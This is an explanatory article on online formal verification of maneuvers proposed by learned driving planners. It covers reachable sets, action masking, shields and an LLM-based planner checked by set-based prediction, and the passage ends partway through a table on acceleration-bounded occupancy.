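# Online verification of arbitrary driving maneuvers proposed by a learned planner

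## What does it mean to verify a driving maneuver while the car is moving?

An automated car plans its next few seconds of motion many times a second. Online verification means proving that a planned motion meets a formal safety condition before the car carries it out. A separate program attempts the proof while the car drives, using the traffic around it at that moment, and if the proof fails, the car does something else. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove that a program or circuit meets its specification instead of testing it on examples. Researchers who apply it to driving call the automated car the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other cars.

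### From sensors to steering

Most automated cars divide the driving task among several programs. In *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, Iberraken and Adouane (2023) list localization (working out where the car is), perception, motion planning, decision-making and control, and report that this modular design is the most common in the industry. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The planner uses that list and the route to choose a motion. The controller turns the motion into steering, throttle and brake commands, and corrects them when the car drifts from the plan.

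The alternative is an end-to-end system, in which one trained network turns sensor data into driving commands. ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau presented in 1989, computed a steering angle from a camera and a laser range finder. NVIDIA's PilotNet later did much the same from the raw pixels of a single front camera.

A learned planner gets its behavior from training, whether by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning), from recordings of human drivers (imitation), or from a generative model. Planners differ in what they output to the rest of the car, which matters for verification.

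Some planners output a named action, such as "change to the left lane", and leave conventional software to work out the details. Team VictorTango's car in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, followed this pattern with hand-built software that chose from a list including a "merge driver" and a "left turn driver".

Other planners output a control input, a steering and acceleration command for the next instant. A single command does not specify where the car will be in three seconds, so the checking program has to compute that. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) describes a procedure that starts from the command u(t) and the state x(t), a vector of quantities such as position, speed and direction. The procedure computes the states of the ego vehicle and the surrounding vehicles at t + Δt, t + 2Δt and so on up to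 t + NΔt, then judges the command by whether those states are safe.

A planner can also output a whole trajectory, which gives positions, speeds and headings over time, perhaps with one entry for every tenth of a second. Unlike a list of named actions, a trajectory can describe motions that have no name, such as easing half a meter to the left past a cyclist while slowing a little. Most work on online verification concerns trajectories.

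Online verification depends on two time spans, the planning cycle and the planning horizon. The planning cycle is the time between one plan and the next. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff describe rates of 20 plans a second and higher as fast, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds per cycle for the check and the rest of the cycle's computation. The planning horizon is how far ahead in time the trajectory reaches, typically a few seconds, although the car drives only the first stretch before a new plan replaces it.

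The horizon cannot be too short, because a motion that is safe for half a second may lead straight into a wall. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) bases it on the time the car needs to reach a safe state, and uses an emergency deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise. At 50 km/h, a car braking at this rate takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 meters to stop. Gentler braking would be more comfortable, but it would lengthen the horizon. Other road users could then reach more places within it, so more plans would fail the check.

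### Three things that people call safety

People who call an automated car safe often mean that it rarely crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in a benchmark adjusted to the areas where Waymo drives. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found a lower crash rate, using federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and counting only crashes that a driver would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate, ranging from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

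This is good evidence about past driving. Waymo itself calls the data retrospective validation and uses other methods to judge whether its system is ready. A rate averaged over millions of miles cannot establish whether the lane change a car is about to begin will be safe.

Rates also take a long time to establish. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* cites an estimate that self-driving vehicles must drive 440 million km to show with 95% confidence that they outperform humans, and adds that each major software change requires the same distance again. Waymo took years to accumulate its total of about 437 million km. The distance needed depends on the outcome measured, since rarer outcomes require more driving. Waymo's reductions in injury crashes, for example, are statistically significant.

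Computer scientists may instead use "safety" to mean a proof that for every input in a stated range, the network's output meets a stated condition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest that compares tools for such proofs on scalability and speed. Scalability matters because the tool has to follow the whole range of inputs through the network's layers, which takes more work in a bigger network.

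Few results of this kind exist for driving. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public papers on end-to-end driving improve measured safety without giving formal guarantees, and that formal verification of such large driving networks is much less developed than benchmarking. Whether an output leads to a collision also depends on how the car and everyone around it move afterward, so a safety proof would have to include a model of traffic as well as the network.

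Online verification checks only one trajectory, starting from the car's current state, among the road users that the car has detected. It doesn't establish how the planner would behave in other states, but that does no harm as long as the next planning cycle brings a new proposal and a new check.

### Why nobody has to look inside the network

The checking program is a safety layer between the planner and the controller. In the design of Pek and colleagues, its only inputs are the planned trajectories and the detected obstacles. It does the same calculation on a given forty-point trajectory whether a short formula or a network with ten billion parameters produced it. The amount of computation depends on factors such as the length of the horizon and the number of road users nearby, not on the size of the network.

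Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the planner without redoing the safety argument. Pek and colleagues conclude that the planner does not need certification under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles. The verification layer does need it, but its prototypes were only a few thousand lines of code, and the researchers expect that companies can prove code of that length correct with existing tools.

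A large network still takes up part of the planning cycle, which leaves less time for verification. A more serious limit is that the layer depends on perception, even though it is independent of the planner. If the car fails to detect a cyclist, the layer will check the trajectory as if the cyclist were not there. Pek and Althoff explicitly assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view.

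### What a guarantee promises

A formal guarantee is a conclusion proved from a model and a set of assumptions. It applies only when the assumptions hold, but in that case it has no exceptions.

The proof that a maneuver is safe depends on assumptions about how other road users move. In their evaluation, Pek and colleagues assumed that vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² and pedestrians at no more than 0.6 m/s². Under that assumption, a pedestrian who is standing still can move at most 1.2 meters in the next two seconds, and the check can prove that a car that keeps clear of this area will not hit her during that time. But if she bolts into the road at 2 m/s², she covers 4 meters in those two seconds, and the car could hit her even though the proof is valid under its assumption.

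Researchers use traffic rules to narrow down what they assume other road users may do. If they assumed less and allowed every physically possible motion, an oncoming car might cross the center line at any moment, and the ego vehicle could seldom prove a motion safe on an ordinary two-lane road. Vanholme (2012), in *Highly Automated Driving on Highways based on Legal Safety*, built a highway driving system on such rule-based assumptions. The system avoids accidents when everybody respects the rules and drives defensively to avoid most accidents when somebody does not.

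In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) applied the concept to city traffic. They call an automated car legally safe if it never causes an accident, however other road users behave within the traffic rules. These rules come from sources such as the United Nations' 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The model represents them as restrictions on other road users, such as no driving backward in a lane and no changing into a lane for oncoming traffic. When a road user breaks a rule, the prediction drops the corresponding restriction for that road user.

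Legal safety concerns whether the automated car causes collisions, so it differs from a crash rate. If another driver runs into an automated car waiting at a red light, the car is still legally safe, but Waymo's statistics would include the crash because they count crashes regardless of fault. A fleet with an excellent crash rate could still occasionally cause a collision, which legal safety rules out under its assumptions. Pek and Althoff mention as an advantage that, after a collision, one can verifiably argue that somebody else violated the traffic rules. This helps settle liability more than it helps the people in the cars.

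### Why the check happens on the road

Doing the proofs in advance would remove the 50-millisecond deadline, but there are too many traffic situations to cover. Pek and colleagues estimate the number by describing each of ten surrounding road users with four variables, each of five lanes with three, and the ego vehicle with eight, for a total of 63 variables. If each can take 20 values, there are 20⁶³, or about 10⁸², distinct situations.

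The figure only rules out checking situations one at a time. A proof can cover infinitely many states at once, and researchers have proved properties of lane-change controllers and adaptive cruise control in advance. But these proofs are hard to extend. Pek and colleagues point out that the logical formulas become complicated for complex systems and that somebody has to adapt them to new scenarios.

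*Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification*, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) description of a joint project with Ford, gives a more basic reason for verifying maneuvers during the drive, which is that nobody knows beforehand what environment the car will meet. A check during the drive deals only with the situation the car is actually in, including the other cars and their distances, so it cannot miss a scenario because an engineer failed to think of it.

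Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2007), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars using Verification Techniques*, proposed applying verification online, with imprecise data on the positions and speeds of other traffic. Althoff and Dolan (2014) gave an early full account for road vehicles in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. Their method predicts every place the automated car could occupy, given sensor noise, disturbances and an imperfectly known starting state, and every place other road users could occupy. If the two do not overlap at any time, the motion is safe with respect to the modeled uncertainties and behaviors. Althoff and Dolan showed that the method was applicable in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

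Later work applied the same principle to a different kind of planner. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions, and a check based on the same kind of set prediction keeps the car within safe states.

Action masking is an older and simpler way to make a learned planner provably safe. It gives the planner a short list of maneuvers and removes the unsafe ones before the planner chooses, so the car can drive only in ways that somebody designed beforehand. Online verification raises the question of whether the planner could instead propose any maneuver, provided a program checks each one.

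The safety results in the 2020 study by Pek and colleagues are encouraging. In critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, their car executed only safe trajectories, even when the planner was unaware of other road users. But such a planner relies on the safety layer to intervene whenever traffic gets in its way, and a car that spends much of its time on emergency plans is of little use. Letting a planner propose any maneuver is therefore worthwhile only if a good share of its proposals pass the check.

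## How do guarantees work when the planner may choose only from a fixed set of actions?

Action masking works with a fixed action set, a finite list of maneuvers that engineers write in advance. The planner can pick only actions that have already passed verification, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well it chooses, even early in training, when a reinforcement learning agent acts almost at random.

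*High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to simulated highways. The agent was a neural network that estimated the long-term value of each action from 13 numbers describing the situation. It learned to stay close to a desired speed by changing lanes. The safety check masked actions that would not leave a safe braking distance. The agent learned the task without causing a collision and outperformed a complex rule-based program.

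### Masking four actions on a highway

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) presents a more thorough check for four actions of the ego vehicle: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, continue in its lane, or stay in its lane under a special cruise control. The cruise control was only for emergencies, so the learned planner had three options in normal driving.

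Suppose the car is in the middle lane of three. The safety layer first discards actions that make no sense, such as changing left from the leftmost lane. In this case, all three options remain. A conventional trajectory planner then works out how the car could carry out each one. It samples many combinations of duration, final speed and sideways offset, up to 2.7 seconds ahead, and drops motions the car cannot physically follow. A cost function ranks the rest. Lane changes are assumed to take two seconds.

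A program called SPOT predicts every area that the surrounding vehicles could occupy during those seconds without exceeding their physical limits or breaking traffic rules. As in Althoff and Dolan's method, the action fails if the ego vehicle's occupancy overlaps one of these areas. The layer also attaches a full-braking trajectory to the end of each motion. The car never drives this trajectory, which serves only to test whether the motion ends in an invariably safe state, from which the car can avoid collisions forever.

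The check produces a mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry per action. Suppose the network gives the left change a probability of 50%, staying in the lane 30% and the right change 20%, and the left change has failed the check. The program normally picks an action by adding random noise to the logarithm of each probability and taking the largest sum. The mask sets the sum for the left change to minus infinity, so it can never be picked. The other two actions keep their relative odds, and their probabilities rise to 60% and 40%. Krasowski and colleagues showed that the mask does not change the objective of their learning algorithm or its gradient, so training can proceed as usual.

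If every option fails, the cruise control takes over. A separate proof shows that it keeps a safe distance for an unlimited time, so the guarantee extends beyond the 2.7 seconds that the planner considers.

### What the highway tests found

The researchers trained and tested their agents on highD, a set of drone recordings with 5.1 hours of traffic on German highways. In each recording, they replaced one vehicle with the agent, which had to reach the spot the human driver had reached about 12 seconds later. They used a plain feed-forward network and an LSTM, which can store information about earlier moments.

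| Network | Safety layer | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Feed-forward | no | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| LSTM | yes | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Feed-forward | yes | 0.0% | 75.4% |

A collision in about 1% of 12-second episodes amounts to one about every 20 minutes, which no road authority would accept. With the layer, the agents caused no collisions in training or testing. This count excludes collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause. These can occur because the other cars replay their recorded paths, so a car behind does not brake for the ego vehicle, which was not in the recording.

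The agents with the layer also never broke the required safe distance, which was

d = (v_f² − v_l²) / (2a) + v_f · t,

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and the leading car, a is a maximum deceleration of 11.5 m/s², and t is a reaction time of 0.32 seconds. For two cars that both travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), this comes to only 9.6 meters. The human drivers in the recordings sometimes followed more closely than the formula allows.

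Agents missed more goals with the layer on. To find out why, the researchers swapped the training and test conditions. Agents trained without the layer but tested with it reached 87% of goals and caused no collisions. Training with the layer made almost no difference for the LSTM, so the restriction during the drive explains its missed goals. The feed-forward network reached fewer goals when it had trained with the layer (75%) than when it had trained without it (87%).

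Agents trained with the layer collided in 23% (LSTM) and 27% (feed-forward) of test scenarios when it was removed, and they reached far fewer goals than agents trained without it. They had never been in a dangerous situation or received the penalty for one, so they had not learned to avoid it. Even if a network drives a million steps behind a mask without a crash, that does not show that it can drive safely without one.

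Two things limit the conclusions from these tests. The recordings contain about one lane change per ten scenarios, and the trained agents made about two, so the tests mostly covered staying in a lane. The agents with the layer also drove more cautiously than normal drivers in dense traffic, because the areas that other vehicles could occupy left little free space.

### From four actions to sixty-four

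Three options are enough for a highway but not for a city, where the car also has to turn and cross intersections. A follow-up by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, has the agent choose a lane (left, current or right), a direction at the next intersection (up to three) and one of seven accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s² for each action. This gives 3 × 3 × 7 = 63 combinations, and an emergency action brings the total to 64.

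The numbers of options for each part of an action multiply, so every refinement adds many actions. Allowing 14 accelerations instead of seven would double the number of regular actions to 126, and the layer might need to generate and check a trajectory for each. An intersection with more than four arms also requires a longer list of actions.

The system was tested on recordings from three intersections in Aachen, Germany, without pedestrians or cyclists. The agents with the full safety layer again caused no collisions, while agents without it collided in 1.4% to 7.2% of test scenarios. But the agents with the full layer reached their goal in only 25% to 30% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the others.

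The fixed list does not by itself explain this, because the agents without the layer used the same list. An additional experiment suggests that the intersection check is responsible. With only the check on lanes and following distances, agents reached 55% to 76% of goals, more than agents with no check at two of the three intersections, although they still collided in 1.9% to 4.6% of cases. The intersection check treats the area where two paths cross as occupied from the earliest time another vehicle could reach it. It does not account for traffic lights or right of way, so even a car that must stop counts as blocking the crossing. The researchers left out a fourth, more complex junction because the safe agent mostly stopped there.

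A planner that could propose any trajectory would face the same problem if the check predicted traffic in the same way. It might find a motion that passes the check when all 63 listed ones fail, for example by slowing a little earlier and getting through before the other car could arrive, but it could not make the predicted areas smaller. Krasowski and colleagues call for more traffic rules and better predictions, and also for online verification of arbitrary maneuvers.

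### Joining verified pieces of motion

Action masking uses a list of decisions and does the entire proof during the drive. Another approach uses a list of short pieces of motion and does the hardest part of the proof in advance. This produces a maneuver automaton, which is a collection of verified pieces and a record of which piece may follow which.

*Formal Verification of Maneuver Automata for Parameterized Motion Primitives* (Heß, Althoff and Sattel, 2014) presents a version for cars. Before the drive, the method computes a reachable set for each piece, containing every state the car could reach while attempting that piece, given sensor noise, disturbances and an inexact starting position. This computation requires a detailed model of the tires, steering and controller, and is too slow to run during the drive.

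Two pieces fit together if every state in which the car could finish one is a permitted starting state for the next. In symbols, the condition is

Rᵢ(t_end) ⊂ Rᵢ₊₁(0),

where Rᵢ(t_end) is the reachable set at the end of piece i and Rᵢ₊₁(0) is the starting set of the piece after it. If the condition holds at each joint, the proof for the whole chain follows from the proofs for its parts, however long the chain is.

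The condition usually does not hold by chance. The algorithm of Heß and colleagues first guesses each starting set and computes the end set of each piece. Where an end set sticks out of the next starting set, the algorithm enlarges that starting set to contain all the end sets that lead into it, then recomputes the piece. A larger starting set produces a larger end set, which may no longer fit inside the starting set after it, so the algorithm repeats these steps until every end set fits. It may never finish, in which case the engineers have to redesign the controller or the pieces, or give up some of the connections.

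Their demonstration had nine pieces, built from three ranges of curvature: left, straight and right. A piece called LS, for example, goes from a left curve to straight driving. Within each range, speed and curvature can take any value, and the proof covers all of them, so the nine pieces represent infinitely many trajectories. These include sideways accelerations of up to 4.2 m/s² and make up roughly half of the spiral-shaped paths that the car could physically drive at that speed.

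The speed was much more restricted, to 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) plus or minus 0.2 m/s. Covering everything from standstill to 130 km/h would take about 90 bands of this width. The researchers kept the example small so that a reader could grasp the diagram, and in principle the method allows any number of ranges. Wider bands would reduce the count, but they would also enlarge the reachable sets, so the car would need more free road to pass the check.

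During the drive, the program predicts where other vehicles could be, searches for a chain of pieces, and checks whether their stored reachable sets overlap with the predictions. It can also adjust speed and curvature within the verified ranges to smooth the ride, without repeating any proof. Heß and colleagues intended this for collision avoidance in a car with a human driver. The system would stay passive while many safe plans existed and intervene when only one or a few were left. Their example has no learned planner, but the proof does not depend on how the pieces are selected, so a trained network could select them.

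### What a list gives and what it costs

The main advantage of a fixed set of actions is that there are few to check. The safety layer can check each one before the planner chooses, and if all of them fail, it can start the emergency maneuver immediately. If the planner can instead choose any steering angle and acceleration, no program can check the options one by one, so masking unsafe actions requires a description of the whole region of safe values.

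A fixed set of actions also makes learning simpler. An agent that chooses steering and pedal positions directly has infinitely many options at each instant and must find long sequences of good ones before it receives any reward. With three options that each last for seconds, an agent finds useful behavior quickly. The mask also removes bad options from the search. On the highway recordings, agents with the safety layer needed one million training steps instead of three million, although each step took much longer to compute with the layer.

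A short list is also easier to audit. An engineer can read all of it, then look at the mask for any moment of a drive and see, for example, that the car stayed in its lane because the left lane change had failed the check. A regulator can ask for test results on each entry.

The first drawback of a fixed set is that its choices are coarse. In the highway study, a lane change lasted two seconds and the agent could not abandon it partway. Human drivers take longer over a lane change when there is room, or start one, see a motorcycle and go back. A fixed set can include such variants, but somebody has to think of, define and test each one, and each gives the layer another action to check.

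A second, conventional planner turns each action into a motion. It determines how smoothly the car moves and how tight a gap it can use, and training the learned planner does not improve it. If it samples too few trajectories, an action can fail the check even though a safe way to perform it exists.

Finally, the car cannot do anything outside the list. If traffic has to form a lane for an ambulance, the right response may be to roll half onto the shoulder at walking pace and wait at an angle. A car with the four highway actions would stay in its lane under cruise control, which may meet the proof's definition of safety but still leave the ambulance stuck.

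SPOT's predictions and the overlap test apply to any trajectory, so the check does not need a fixed list of actions. Krasowski and colleagues note that one could extend their method to continuous actions by converting a sequence of them into a trajectory. The list guarantees that there are only a few trajectories to test and that a planner has prepared them properly.

### Making a new list for every situation

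One way to loosen the restriction is to let the list of actions change with the traffic. *Amortized Q-learning with Model-based Action Proposals for Autonomous Driving on Highways* (Mirchevska, Hügle and colleagues, 2020) replaces named maneuvers with gaps, the spaces between two vehicles in the same lane. A trajectory planner plans up to six seconds ahead to find which gaps the car can reach safely. The learned planner receives the position, speed and length of each reachable gap and selects one. The trajectory planner then drives the car there along the best trajectory it has found.

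The number of options changes over time, and each can involve a quick lane change, a slow one, or braking before changing lanes. The agent keeps its chosen gap until the car reaches it or no longer can, so it does not have to choose again every second.

This agent and one with three fixed actions, including lane changes that always took three seconds, reached similar average speeds in 80 randomly generated scenarios on a simulated three-lane highway. Both used the same trajectory planner and the same reward. Limiting the agent to fixed actions therefore reduced performance very little in ordinary traffic.

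The difference appeared in two deliberately hard scenarios. In the first, slow cars surround the ego vehicle and match its speed, and the way out is to move to the middle lane, from where a gap on the far right opens up. A three-second lane change does not fit, so the agent with fixed actions stayed where it was, while the gap-based agent changed lanes more slowly and got out. In the second, the only way forward is to brake, drop into a gap behind and then overtake. Braking reduces the reward at first, but the gap-based agent had learned that it leads to more reward later. None of the four comparison agents solved either scenario.

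Choosing a gap is a partial step toward arbitrary maneuvers. It gives the learned planner many more possible motions than three fixed actions do, but the learned planner can specify only the gap, and the conventional planner still designs the motion. The learned planner cannot, for example, request a little extra room when passing a cyclist. The researchers also left out direct changes across two lanes because safety is harder to guarantee with more vehicles involved.

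The safety check was weaker too. The trajectory planner assumed that the relevant surrounding vehicles would hold their speed, and it kept a time margin to them. This assumption excludes a car that brakes hard, which SPOT's predictions would include. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how flexible the actions are than about whether their safety can be guaranteed.

### Three shields for one highway

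Researchers still use fixed action sets. The organizers of the ABZ 2025 conference on formal methods challenged participants to make reinforcement learning agents drive safely on a simulated highway. The agents choose from five actions: faster, slower, no change, left lane and right lane. Several groups responded with a shield, another name for a safety layer around a learning agent.

Action masking is a form of pre-shielding, which restricts the options before the agent chooses. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) distinguishes this from post-shielding, which stops an unsafe action after the choice.

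In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) had the agent rank its actions from best to worst. A shield then checks the actions in that order using model checking, which searches the possible states of a system for one that breaks a rule. A full search for a highway would be enormous, so the shield sets its model to the current traffic and looks only as far as the next decision. If it finds a way that an action could lead to a violation, it moves on to the next one, and it stops at the first action without such a counterexample. This takes less work than computing a complete mask when the top-ranked action is usually acceptable.

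The rule was that the time-to-collision with any other vehicle must never drop below two seconds. Time-to-collision is the distance between two cars divided by the speed at which they approach each other. Two seconds matches a Japanese safety standard and United Nations guidelines on collision warnings. Two cars five meters apart at the same speed have an infinite time-to-collision because they are not approaching each other, but five meters is not enough if the car in front brakes hard. The protection therefore depends on which movements of other cars the model includes before the next decision. In tests on one-lane and three-lane highways, Tran and colleagues report that the shield effectively prevented collisions with only minor losses in driving efficiency.

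Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues used post-shielding with a few simple rules in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. If the gap to the car in front is smaller than a calculated safe distance, the shield replaces the agent's chosen action with "slower". They verified the rules beforehand, but caution that a running system is not guaranteed to always return to a safe state, for instance if it observes traffic too rarely or another car moves abruptly.

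*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives the strongest proof. It uses a theorem prover to show that a car in a single lane never collides, however long the trip, if each of its commands satisfies a certain condition. The proof holds for any speed limit, braking power and reaction time within stated bounds. During the drive, the shield checks each action against the condition and, from those that pass, picks the one to which the agent assigns the highest probability.

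A toy example in their paper illustrates such a condition. A car at position p must keep its position positive, and it chooses a velocity v that it may hold for up to T seconds. The safe choices are those with p + T·v > 0. If p is 10 meters and T is 2 seconds, any velocity above −5 m/s is safe, and the proof covers all of them at once. The five actions in this work came from the challenge, and the proof did not require them. The drawback is that the full proof covers only one lane, with cars ahead or behind, and not lane changes.

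Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator did not match the challenge's written specification, so a proof about the specification does not apply to the simulator. They uncovered many unsafe behaviors in agents trained in the simulator.

### A language model with twelve options

*SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to choose from a fixed set of actions. A program describes the traffic to the model in sentences, and the model replies with a ranked list of action pairs, usually its best three. Each pair combines a change of speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane (current, left or right), so there are twelve possible pairs.

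The check does not begin with a trajectory. It first translates each pair into a logical formula. "Accelerate and follow the lane" becomes

G(a > 0.2 m/s²) ∧ G(in current lane),

where a is the acceleration, G means "at every moment up to the horizon" and ∧ means "and". The program then computes the set of all states that the car could reach while it obeys the formula and avoids the places where other vehicles might be. If this set becomes empty at some point, no motion of that kind is safe, and the program tries the next pair. This avoids a weakness of sampling, which can miss a safe way to perform an action.

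A set that stays nonempty is less conclusive than one that becomes empty, because the program computes an over-approximation, which may contain states that the real car cannot reach. A trajectory planner still has to find a drivable motion inside the set, and *SanDRA* computes an emergency trajectory in parallel in case it finds none.

In one example, the car approaches an intersection at 7.7 m/s and the passenger has asked it to drive faster. The language model, GPT-4o, suggests accelerating into the right lane. The reachable set becomes empty after 2.4 seconds because the vehicle ahead blocks the way. GPT-4o's second suggestion, to change lanes at constant speed, also fails. The third, to slow down in the current lane, passes. When three German traffic rules are added to the check, the third suggestion fails too, because the car is already going too fast to keep a safe distance without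 braking abruptly. The car then follows an emergency trajectory to a standstill.

Across 800 recorded urban scenarios, at least one of the model's three suggestions was safe in 99.8% of cases on average. This test is generous because it checks the suggestions only against what the other vehicles actually did, not everything they might have done, and it leaves out traffic rules. After additional training on highway recordings, more than 99% of first suggestions were safe. But over 98% of the examples in both the training and test recordings were lane following, so a model that had mainly learned to stay in its lane would also score well.

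The tests in which the car's decisions affected the simulated traffic are more informative. They compared *SanDRA* with DiLu, which also uses a language model to drive but has no formal check. Each version completed 30 six-second runs in three settings: four lanes, four lanes with denser traffic, and five lanes with denser traffic. Some versions of *SanDRA* predicted only the most likely motion of each vehicle, while others used set-based prediction, which covers every motion the motion model allows.

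| Version | Runs without collision | Time steps with emergency action | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3%, 53.3%, 76.7% | not applicable | 117, 95, 102 m |
| Most likely motion | 83.3%, 73.3%, 83.3% | 6.5%, 6.8%, 7.3% | 114, 94, 99 m |
| Most likely motion, traffic rules | 100%, 96.7%, 100% | 25.2%, 25.0%, 26.1% | 84, 68, 73 m |
| Set-based | 100%, 100%, 100% | 3.8%, 7.4%, 7.9% | 114, 89, 86 m |
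| Set-based, traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 25.9%, 26.9%, 25.8% | 86, 70, 72 m |

The version that checked actions only against the most likely motion of other traffic still crashed, and in the easiest setting it crashed more often than DiLu, which had no such check. With set-based prediction, the car had no collisions in any of the three settings. In the lightest traffic, it drove almost as far as with DiLu and used the emergency action in 3.8% of time steps. Thirty short runs per setting are too few to establish a low crash rate, but they show that the car can keep moving under a strict check.

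Adding traffic rules restricted the car much more. It spent about a quarter of its time on emergency actions and covered 16% to 25% less distance than with set-based prediction alone. Part of this comes from the simulator, which often starts the car too close to the vehicle in front, so it has to brake for the first few steps to restore the legal distance. Reducing the number of emergency actions would require relaxing the rules or repairing a trajectory that breaks one, instead of rejecting it and moving on to the next item on the list.

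## How is an arbitrary proposed trajectory checked?

A planner without a fixed action set can propose an untried motion. The safety layer can still apply Althoff and Dolan's overlap test, but it must first compute the areas that the ego vehicle and other road users could occupy at each moment up to the planning horizon.

### What a proposal must contain

The check requires a trajectory's timing as well as its path, because whether a path is safe depends on when the car is at each point along it. Althoff and Dolan use the example of an intersection, which a car could cross arbitrarily slowly without changing its path. A two-second crossing may fit between two trucks where a six-second crossing does not.

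The car must also be able to drive the trajectory, because otherwise the proof would apply to a motion the car cannot perform. *CommonRoad Drivability Checker*, by Pek, Rusinov and colleagues, presents an open-source toolbox that tests planned motions for collisions, for leaving the road and for kinematic feasibility. According to CommonRoad's *Tutorial 00*, a motion is kinematically feasible if a specified vehicle model can execute it.

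A network can easily propose something that no car can do. Taking a bend with a 50-meter radius at 30 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r = 18 m/s², but tires on a dry road manage only about 10 m/s². Braking and steering also share this grip. A common model of the limit is

√(a_long² + a_lat²) ≤ a_max,

where a_long is the acceleration along the direction of travel and a_lat is the sideways acceleration. With a limit of 10 m/s², a car that brakes at 8 m/s² has 6 m/s² left for steering.

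Planners that output one command at a time need to be adapted to produce a trajectory that can be checked. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff had their network output commands for a two-second horizon in steps of 0.04 seconds. A vehicle model then turns these commands into a trajectory for the safety layer.

The check can ignore how the planner arrived at its proposal, including the planner's own forecast of the traffic. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, tested this in a parking lot with a planner that did not account for pedestrians. It kept proposing that a self-driving BMW follow a fixed path at 2 m/s. When a pedestrian blocked the path, new proposals failed the check, and the car followed the last trajectory that had passed, which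 ended by braking to a stop. A few seconds later the pedestrian walked away, a new trajectory passed, and the car could continue. The test was mild, with one pedestrian and a car at walking speed, but the planner contributed nothing to the car's safety.

### Predicting every permitted motion

A proof has to cover unlikely motions by other traffic as well as likely ones. The prediction program SPOT, which Krasowski and colleagues used in their highway study, considers maneuvers such as full acceleration, full braking and arbitrary lane changes, according to its CommonRoad web page.

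The mathematical basis is the reachable set, which contains every state that a vehicle could be in at a given time. Koschi and Althoff describe a vehicle's state s by its position, speed and heading. Its driver influences the state through inputs u, such as steering and braking. The reachable set at time t is

R(t) is the set of all states χ(t; s₀, u) that can be reached at time t from an initial state s₀ in S₀, using an input u that keeps u(τ) in U and the state χ(τ; s₀, u) in S for all τ from 0 to t.

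Here χ(t; s₀, u) is the state after t seconds if the vehicle starts in s₀ and its driver applies the inputs u. S₀ contains all states the vehicle might be in now, since the sensors measure its state imperfectly. U contains the inputs that the model allows, and S contains the states it allows, for example those below a maximum speed. The inputs may change at any moment, so the reachable set includes the states reached by a driver who accelerates and then brakes.

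The check needs areas of road instead of states, so it uses the occupancy O(t), which consists of every point that the vehicle covers in at least one of its reachable states. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) computes it by adding the vehicle's outline to each reachable position. If the center of a 4.5-meter car could be anywhere along 10 meters of lane, its occupancy is 14.5 meters long.

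Nobody can compute these sets exactly for a realistic vehicle on a real road. Althoff notes that exact occupancies are available only for rather simple models, such as a point that moves with limited speed or acceleration. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, therefore compute over-approximations, which are larger sets that certainly contain the exact ones. They obtain these from abstractions. A model M₂ is an abstraction of a model M₁ if

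R(t; M₁) ⊆ R(t; M₂) at all times t,

so that the simpler model can do everything the original can, and usually more.

### Three simple models in place of an exact one

Wang and Althoff use three abstractions, each of which keeps some restrictions on a vehicle and ignores the rest.

The acceleration-bounded abstraction treats the vehicle as a point that can accelerate in any direction, but never by more than a_max. If the driver did nothing, the vehicle would continue in a straight line at its current speed. Full acceleration in one direction for t seconds moves it away from that line by ½·a_max·t². All reachable positions therefore lie in a circle with center c(t) and radius r(t):

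c(t) = p₀ + v₀·t,  r(t) = ½·a_max·t²,

where p₀ is the current position and v₀ the current velocity. The radius grows with the square of time, so a horizon that is twice as long makes it four times as large. The next table gives the radius for the bound that Wang and Althoff use for cars and for the default bounds of Koschi and Althoff.

| Road user and acceleration bound | After 0.4 s | After 1 s | After 2 s |
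|---|---|---|---|
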